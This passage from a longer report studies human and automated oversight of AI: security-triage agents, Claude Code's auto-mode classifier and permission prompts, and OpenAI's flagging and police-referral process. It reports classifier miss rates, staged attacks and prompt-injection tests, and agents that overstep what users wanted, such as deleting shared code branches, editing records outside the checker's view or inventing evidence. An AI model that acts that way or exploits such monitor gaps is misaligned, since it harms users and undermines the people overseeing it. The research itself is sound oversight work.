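The sample could also improve the agent. Microsoft lets analysts correct the agent's verdicts on emails and save a correction for use in similar cases. Analysts who see only the flagged emails can correct its false alarms but not the attacks it missed.

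### Eleven malicious emails from one company

All of these calculations rest on a small number of emails. The 11 malicious ones came from a single company. Bono used ten of them for the false "harmless" verdicts, and only five harmless emails for the false "malicious" verdicts. The control group, which saw no verdicts, misjudged those five more often than other harmless emails, so they were probably harder than average.

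The agent had originally recognized every attack that the trial presented as missed. Attacks that it misses in practice may be better disguised, so analysts might catch fewer of them than the trial suggests. A real mistake would also come with an explanation that the agent wrote for that email, which might be more convincing than one borrowed from another email.

The analysts worked for less than an hour on average, using an agent that was new to them. Trust may grow after months of mostly correct verdicts, and attention can decline as people answer the same kind of prompt repeatedly. The analysts also judged emails addressed to strangers at another company. An analyst at the recipient's company could ask the recipient whether they were expecting an invoice.

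Microsoft had an interest in a favorable result, although Bono published the 46% miss rate. An independent team could repeat the trial with mistakes an agent actually made, and also report the blind group's errors.

### Other tests with security analysts

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an alert-investigating agent made by the company Dropzone AI. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study randomly assigned 148 security staff to work with or without the agent. Each investigated two alerts, one about unauthorized access to stored files and one about failed logins. Those with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Their accuracy was 97% on the first alert, compared with 86% for those without the agent, and 85% on the second, compared with 81%. The Alliance's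 own summary reports a 22% to 29% improvement in accuracy, which doesn't match these figures.

Both alerts were of a kind where an analyst has to confirm that an attack is real, and the published accounts mention no case in which the agent was wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about automation bias. The radiologists' experiment measured over-reliance by giving people wrong advice. In this study, participants with the agent were about as confident as those without it, which does not show whether they would have followed wrong advice, though Virtualization Review presents it as a sign that they did not rely on the agent too much.

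Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of explaining an AI's recommendation to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with a display of the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when people could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence display they could expand to read the reasons. The novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically.

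Every participant saw recommendations throughout, so the study can't show whether any explanation was better than no AI. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) describes a planned study that would test 40 people with three displays, one of which recommends escalation at a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake is. The published results come from simulations in which fixed rules stand in for analysts. In one simulation, lowering the threshold from 50% to about 9% and escalating the most uncertain alerts cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77. The simulations don't show whether people would follow the recommendation.

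### A companion that gathers the evidence

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI assistant in daily use at a university's security operations centre, whereas the trials above measured people working on prepared cases. Two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built the assistant, called the Companion, around their own tasks.

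Much of that work was copying an address from one system into another to find out which computer it belonged to and whether anyone had linked it to attacks. The Companion does these searches and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read data but can't close a ticket or disable an account, so the analyst makes the final decision.

Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where the Companion had found its evidence. A language model can invent a search result, but separate software captured the screenshots, so analysts could use them to check a claim quickly. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the Companion for 48% of tickets. The screenshots were probably not the only reason for the increase, because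 by then the researchers had also improved the layout of the Companion's reports, and analysts could write their own instructions for it.

Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with six experienced analysts' final reports on 108 tickets. The analysts kept at least some of the draft text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%, so they often accepted the evidence and drew their own conclusion. Of 40 alerts that the Companion called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a rule about a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often used this tool, but the Companion did not have that information.

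The analysts also caught some of the Companion's mistakes. On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "harmless". The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the Companion and the others matters of judgement. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found this out by asking where the address had come from.

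The three most frequent users estimated that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time. The researchers could not time tickets that analysts handled without it. One of the three took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the Companion, well above the 8 minutes the same analyst had estimated for handling a routine ticket by hand, though the measured time includes interruptions.

Banstola and colleagues see the analysts' corrections as a sign that they did not trust the Companion blindly. But all the disagreements described above concern alerts it had called malicious or uncertain. Judging by the published counts, the analysts accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts, the kind that misled analysts most in Microsoft's trial. The analysts may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless and they chose which tickets to give it. Nobody checked those verdicts independently.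 Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets, which could reveal whether any of the 38 was a missed attack.

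## Permission prompts and an automated check in a coding agent

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a developer's files, writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. Most of these commands are routine, such as running a test, but a few could delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from inside the company. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. The deletion was an attempt to help that went further than the user wanted.

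Claude Code originally handled this risk by escalating almost everything to the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user did the analyst's job, often dozens of times a day and in the middle of other work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026, nearly half of the users active in the command-line version had set a rule that let any shell command run without a prompt, or a rule so broad that it had much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The underlying problem is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who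 face many similar requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. It was introduced on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan.

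### Two stages and a limit on blocks

The agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those changes later. The classifier, which is itself a language model, checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and any action it clears runs immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

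| Test actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release what the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. The first stage would flag about nine of the ten and 850 harmless actions. After the second stage, about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones would remain blocked. Five out of six blocks would still be false, but the only result of a false block is usually that the agent receives the reason and tries a different approach.

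The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

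The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier may lack the information to determine whose file or job a command would affect.

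Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the session has no user interface, Claude Code stops instead. Escalation therefore depends on repeated blocks, and a dangerous action that the classifier allows normally runs without human review.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

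The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
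| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught six of them, or 5%. They caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that fooled the classifier were probably harder for testers too. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

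The table also shows that testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked, which casts doubt on the return to manual approval. Users might be more careful when a prompt is unusual and follows several blocks, but the study didn't test that situation.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the testers' two rates compare different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who approved quickly from the start.

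### When asking costs more than it saves

A miss rate of 86.4% is far higher than any in the first section's examples of the cost rule. If the costs stay the same and the reviewer still blocks 10% of harmless actions, asking the reviewer is better than letting the action pass only when the probability of danger is above 2.9%, and better than blocking it only when the probability is below 1.8%. No probability meets both conditions, so there is no escalation band.

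At a probability of 2%, where a review should help most, passing the action costs 200 on average, blocking it costs 196 and asking for a review costs 212. A review that costs more than about 7 is not worthwhile at any probability.

This result depends on figures chosen for a security analyst. A glance at a permission prompt takes seconds, and developers reject about 3% of prompts in practice. If the review costs 1 instead of 20 and the false-alarm rate is 3%, a band reappears between 0.5% and 2.2%. With the 95% miss rate that testers reached after 50 prompts, the band shrinks to between 1.4% and 2.0%. Asking is then useful for a small group of doubtful actions, but asking about every routine command wastes time and probably makes people worse at judging the doubtful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* modelled this feedback with a simulated reviewer.

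### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

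The difference fits the testers' results, but it is weaker evidence because users were not assigned to a mode at random. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of serious cases would be lower there even if the classifier prevented nothing.

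Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

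Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even when the latest models ran without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. Since the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the classifier, the test provides little evidence about how well it works. Later security research has tested such checks against agents told to evade them, and the checks' weaknesses may change with each new version.

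### How far the testers resemble users

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose the dangerous commands and the measures of success. It reported how many dangerous commands the testers blocked, but not how often they or the classifier blocked harmless ones in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% makes such indiscriminate blocking unlikely, though it comes from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

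In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people who have to confirm every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but asks for more independent confirmation and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In March, Willison had argued for using fixed rules to restrict the agent's access to files and the network, because a check based on a language model can give different answers to the same question.

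The testers were also not protecting their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to finish a task in a test environment, so the true miss rate among developers could be well below 86%. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* supports this concern with laboratory evidence that rewards reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets.

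Developers' own accounts suggest that some review permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may have overstated how carefully they read.

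### Tasks where the limits are unclear

The classifier did far worse in an independent test on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The instructions often left it unclear which jobs or files the agent could touch. Claude Code attempted 142 actions that affected something it should have left alone, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%.

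Part of the problem was the exemption for edits inside the project folder. In these tasks, the folder contained files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the program for deleting an object, it often edited the record directly. The classifier never received 51 of the 142 unsafe actions because they were edits of this kind.

The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the safe ones. In the first section's terms, the two error rates add up to slightly more than 1, so its verdicts carried no useful information on these tasks. Ji and colleagues stress that the result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to place permitted and forbidden targets close together.

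In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer models and two other coding agents. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of permitted ones. The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of out-of-scope actions, and the one in Qwen Code missed 80%.

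They traced most of these errors to missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of projects but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the checker wasn't given that rule.

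Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system. When Claude Code's checker judged the same actions again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

The tests with unclear limits therefore measure the wording of the request as much as the quality of the checker. They also support Willison's point about consistency, since the checker missed 13 of the 24 actions in the original run of Claude Code, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted the same actions.

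### Why people stop noticing

The testers' decline resembles one that Mackworth found in 1948, when he had people watch a clock hand for rare irregular movements. Within about half an hour they began to miss more of the movements, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but that urging people to be attentive had no effect. A warning to read every prompt carefully may therefore do little.

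People may detect fewer targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless signal, because they want stronger evidence before they report one, or because they stop looking. In a 1960s experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in rows of six. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained one. Over time, people became more reluctant to report a target but no worse at recognizing one. They also made fewer reports, both correct and false, when targets were rarer.

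Anthropic's published results can't separate these causes. If testers had become more reluctant to refuse, they would also have refused fewer harmless commands as the session went on. The time each tester spent looking at a prompt would help show whether they had read it.

Permission prompts also differ from Mackworth's clock because they stay on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use brief signals, while medical screening images stay visible until the viewer moves on. Research on rare targets in images may therefore be a closer match for permission prompts.

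Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. The hospital's radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than the six did in that session. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in an artificial baggage-screening task missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of bags had one as when 50% did.

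One likely reason is that people's attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to moments when people were thinking about something else.

Rarity probably doesn't explain all of the testers' 86% miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports laboratory miss rates of 40% or more for rare targets, about half the testers' rate. People in those experiments know they are looking for a target, whereas the testers were trying to write code when the prompts interrupted them.

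A coding agent might help its user catch dangerous commands by occasionally showing a fake one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of images. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images with a T and gave feedback after each one, and false alarms stayed rare. Airport security already uses planted images too, projecting weapons into scans of real bags. But in a further experiment, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, and dangerous commands take many forms. Each fake prompt would also interrupt the user.

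### Plans instead of single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people consider plans more carefully than single commands, though the rates don't measure how many dangerous actions people catch. A user may reject a safe plan because it would produce the wrong design, and most single commands should be approved.

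Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on one line, which gives the reviewer less information than a plan or a preview of file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a short command that can run any code in setup.py. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some cases involved both.

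Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. When a model handled eight of the required actions alone and asked about the other ten actions, people blocked 54%. Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the unwanted actions were common, the prompts used plain language and the session was short. Some of the unwanted actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was a smaller mistake than approving a clearly dangerous command.

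A developer may be no better than the classifier at judging whether a long command is dangerous, but knows whose files the agent is allowed to delete and whether a database is in use. The agent could ask about this once, at the start of a task, and the classifier could then check each command against the answer. The classifier would still need to check commands after the user approves a plan, because the agent may depart from the plan. The user could review actions that can't be undone separately. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

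Nobody has shown that users would state the limits well. Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were always complete and correct. Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked.

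## Human review of flagged conversations and posts

Staff at a large chatbot or social network company review what other people have written, unlike the user of a coding agent, who reviews commands that affect their own files. The staff's decision can close someone's account or send police to that person's home. They can't visit the writer or talk to the family, so they often have to guess from the text whether a threat is serious.

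### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible threats of violence in ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, language models that reason about the text, blocklists, and software that recognizes copies of known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the case, treat it as a violation or escalate it.
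3. A small share of cases, those that suggest serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. If the user has committed a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account and tries to block the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
5. If conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

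A case doesn't have to go through every step. For example, OpenAI can ban someone without a deeper investigation, and most bans never involve the police.

Each step needs its own threshold because mistakes at some steps do more harm than at others. A needless first review takes a few minutes and intrudes on the user's privacy. OpenAI can reverse a wrongful ban on appeal, but nobody can undo a police visit, which is a reason to require the strongest evidence for a referral. However, a threat reaches the police only if every stage before the referral catches it. If detection, first review and deeper investigation each caught 80% of the real threats that reached them, only 51% would be caught at all three.

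### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and was found dead at the scene. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that the automated system flagged the posts for human review.

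The reviewers were also concerned. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts were a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The company closed the account for violating its usage policy.

OpenAI did not refer the case because it did not meet the referral threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that, from what it could see at the time, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its rule then required for a referral.

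OpenAI's system for catching banned users did miss a second account belonging to the same person, which the company discovered after the police released the suspect's name. O'Leary didn't say in the letter when the person opened it or whether anything on it had been flagged. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a media report alleging that ChatGPT had discussed violent fantasies and weapon parts with the shooter in the months before the attack. If those conversations took place after the ban, the failure to connect the two accounts may have mattered as much as the decision not to call the police.

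The shooting alone can't show that the referral threshold was too high. That also depends on how many accounts OpenAI banned for similar posts, which it has not published. If it had banned 1,000 and one user went on to kill, the risk from any one account in June 2025 would have been about 0.1%, compared with 20% if it had banned only five.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Those visits did not prevent the shooting, so one more warning might not have. But the police could have considered the posts together with what they knew about the guns, which OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know about.

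### Referral criteria since the shooting

OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria before the shooting became public. O'Leary wrote that several months earlier, the company had consulted experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. According to the letter, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now.

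The people who reached that conclusion knew what the user had gone on to do. A better test would be to mix the old record with similar records from users who harmed nobody, then have reviewers who don't know the outcomes decide which ones to refer.

O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. British Columbia's government began exploring legal action against OpenAI in July. The province's attorney general has since asked the federal government to change the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

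On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or at least 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, quotes the company's claim that these referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". OpenAI's post supports the claim with links to two news reports.

One report concerns a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so his arrest must have been around 20 June. The referral that led to it therefore can't be one of the 200.

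The October post also announced a milder response than a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending a conversation by mistake does little harm, so OpenAI can do so on weaker evidence than it needs for a ban or a referral.

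### How much evidence should a referral need?

The employees who wanted to alert the police in 2025 were in effect arguing for a lower threshold, and OpenAI's revised criteria partly reflect that argument. People who plan violence may not tell a chatbot whom they will attack or when. The police can also find out things that the company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before.

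An attack does far more harm than an unnecessary police visit, which is another reason to refer on weak evidence. Suppose it does 10,000 times as much harm, and a referral prevents one attack in ten. By the same reasoning as the cost rule in the first section, a referral is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. "Credible and imminent" suggests a much higher threshold.

OpenAI itself makes the main arguments for caution. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against both users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families.

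The Brazilian case shows that a referral can lead to much more than a police visit. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts have questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to read whole conversations. If the typical wrongful referral did 100 times as much harm as a police visit, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.1% to about 9%.

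The other difficulty is volume. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them wrote something alarming in a week, that would be 9,000 people. Even if one in 1,000 of those was planning an attack, referring them all would give the police the names of nine people planning attacks and 8,991 others. Police forces would have to investigate about 600 times as many people as OpenAI now refers, and might start to ignore the reports.

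These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how the police respond to a report. A low threshold makes sense if they can check a report quickly and discreetly, but is much harder to defend if a report often leads to an armed visit or weeks in custody.

### Figures OpenAI has not published

The figure of 200 referrals is little help in judging whether the system works. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not disclosed which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the post doesn't give the number of accounts banned.

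To judge the thresholds, outsiders would need at least these figures:

- the number of accounts flagged, reviewed, investigated, banned and referred
- how often two reviewers of the same case disagree, and how often an appeal succeeds
- how long it takes to get from a flag to a referral
- how many referrals the police found to be serious, and how many led them to someone who posed no danger
- how many users later committed serious violence after OpenAI had flagged them without referring them, or had never flagged them at all

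The last figure is the hardest to get, because OpenAI normally can't find out what a banned user does next and would need help from the police. Until it has that information, it will learn about its worst misses mainly from the news, as it did in February.

OpenAI already publishes some related counts on its *Trust & transparency* page, which lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. These figures measure activity, not accuracy, but they would let someone compare one half-year with the next. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to any of the figures above.

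### Predicting when a moderation model is wrong

Posts are easier to study than threats because researchers can compare a model's verdict with a label from a person who has read the post. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used such labels in *LLM Performance Predictors* to train a second, much simpler model that predicts when a moderation model has made a mistake. Most of the researchers work at the company Zefr.

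The moderation model has to answer with a single number that stands for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't settle this". The second model then looks at three kinds of feature:

- the probabilities that the moderation model assigned to the possible answers, including how far the top answer was ahead of the next one
- the confidence that the moderation model reported in words or as a score from 0 to 100
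- whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers

The probabilities were the most useful for most models tested on text. Leaving out the reported confidence raised costs by about 5% to 15%. Asking the moderation model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left those features out.

The two inconclusive answers also need different responses. A senior reviewer may be able to find missing evidence, but if the policy is unclear, someone has to rewrite it, as OpenAI did with its referral criteria, or the same problem will keep coming back.

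The second model uses these features to estimate the probability s that the verdict is correct. The system accepts the verdict if s meets a threshold and otherwise escalates the post. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold, usually near 0.5, that gave the lowest cost on separate data.

A review was estimated to cost about 0.64 times as much as an uncorrected error. The review cost was based on reviewers' hourly pay, and the error cost on the business a company would lose when customers left. At this ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth paying only if the detector's verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

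The researchers tested nine models on a collection of English texts and another of short videos in 12 languages. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which made about 900 judgements of texts and got 150 wrong. "Gap rule" means escalating when the top answer is only slightly more probable than the next. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published accuracy figures, and the costs count each uncorrected error as 1.

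| Rule | Posts escalated | Errors caught | Cost if a review costs 0.64 | Cost if a review costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap rule | 331 | 117 | 245 | 66 |
| Error predictor | 148 | 105 | 140 | 60 |

The error predictor caught nearly as many errors as the gap rule with fewer than half the reviews. But when a review costs 64% as much as an error, using the predictor costs only 7% less than having no reviewers. At that ratio, 64% of escalated posts must be errors for the reviews to break even, and the predictor was only slightly above that, at 71%. Only 35% of the gap rule's escalations were errors, so its reviews cost far more than they save.

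Bachar and colleagues report a much larger saving, with the cost falling from $127 without escalation to $38 with the error predictor. But their formula counts the benefit of each error a reviewer catches twice, because it leaves the cost of that error out of the total and then also subtracts it.

As the last column shows, the result depends heavily on how much an error costs relative to a review. If an error costs ten times as much, the error predictor cuts the total cost by 60%. Missing a threat of violence would cost even more, so a platform should set the threshold in that case to escalate many more posts than either rule did here.

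The error predictor was also less dependable on videos. It distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones better than the simpler confidence scores did for all seven models tested on texts, but for only three of the nine tested on videos. All nine models are now old, and the cost formula does not account for mistakes by reviewers.

A platform can't apply the method directly to police referrals, because the method needs hundreds or thousands of cases with known answers. People can label whether a post breaks a rule against threats, but for most users who write about violence, nobody will ever know whether they were close to committing it.

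### Flags on requests that the model refuses

A monitor may flag a conversation even when the chatbot refused the harmful request. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how often this happens, using simulated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps for an AI agent. They then made copies that were identical up to the point where the agent refused to continue.

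The researchers set each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. In the copies where the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations for most of the models tested. Another monitor, told to judge the tasks' overall purpose, usually gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

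Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, and warn that in practice such flags could interrupt users or send their conversations to human reviewers. That label makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but less sense for one meant to find dangerous people, since someone refused help with an attack may still be planning one. The users in these conversations were pursuing something harmful, so the 28% to 48% doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag innocent people. A single model also wrote all of the agent's messages, and real conversations may look different.

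A platform could separate the two purposes. The monitor that can stop the agent would ignore refused requests, and a second check would look for users who keep making them or who rephrase them until the model complies. Reviewers would then see a pattern of behavior instead of a single refused request. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, the second check would need a false positive limit far below 10%.
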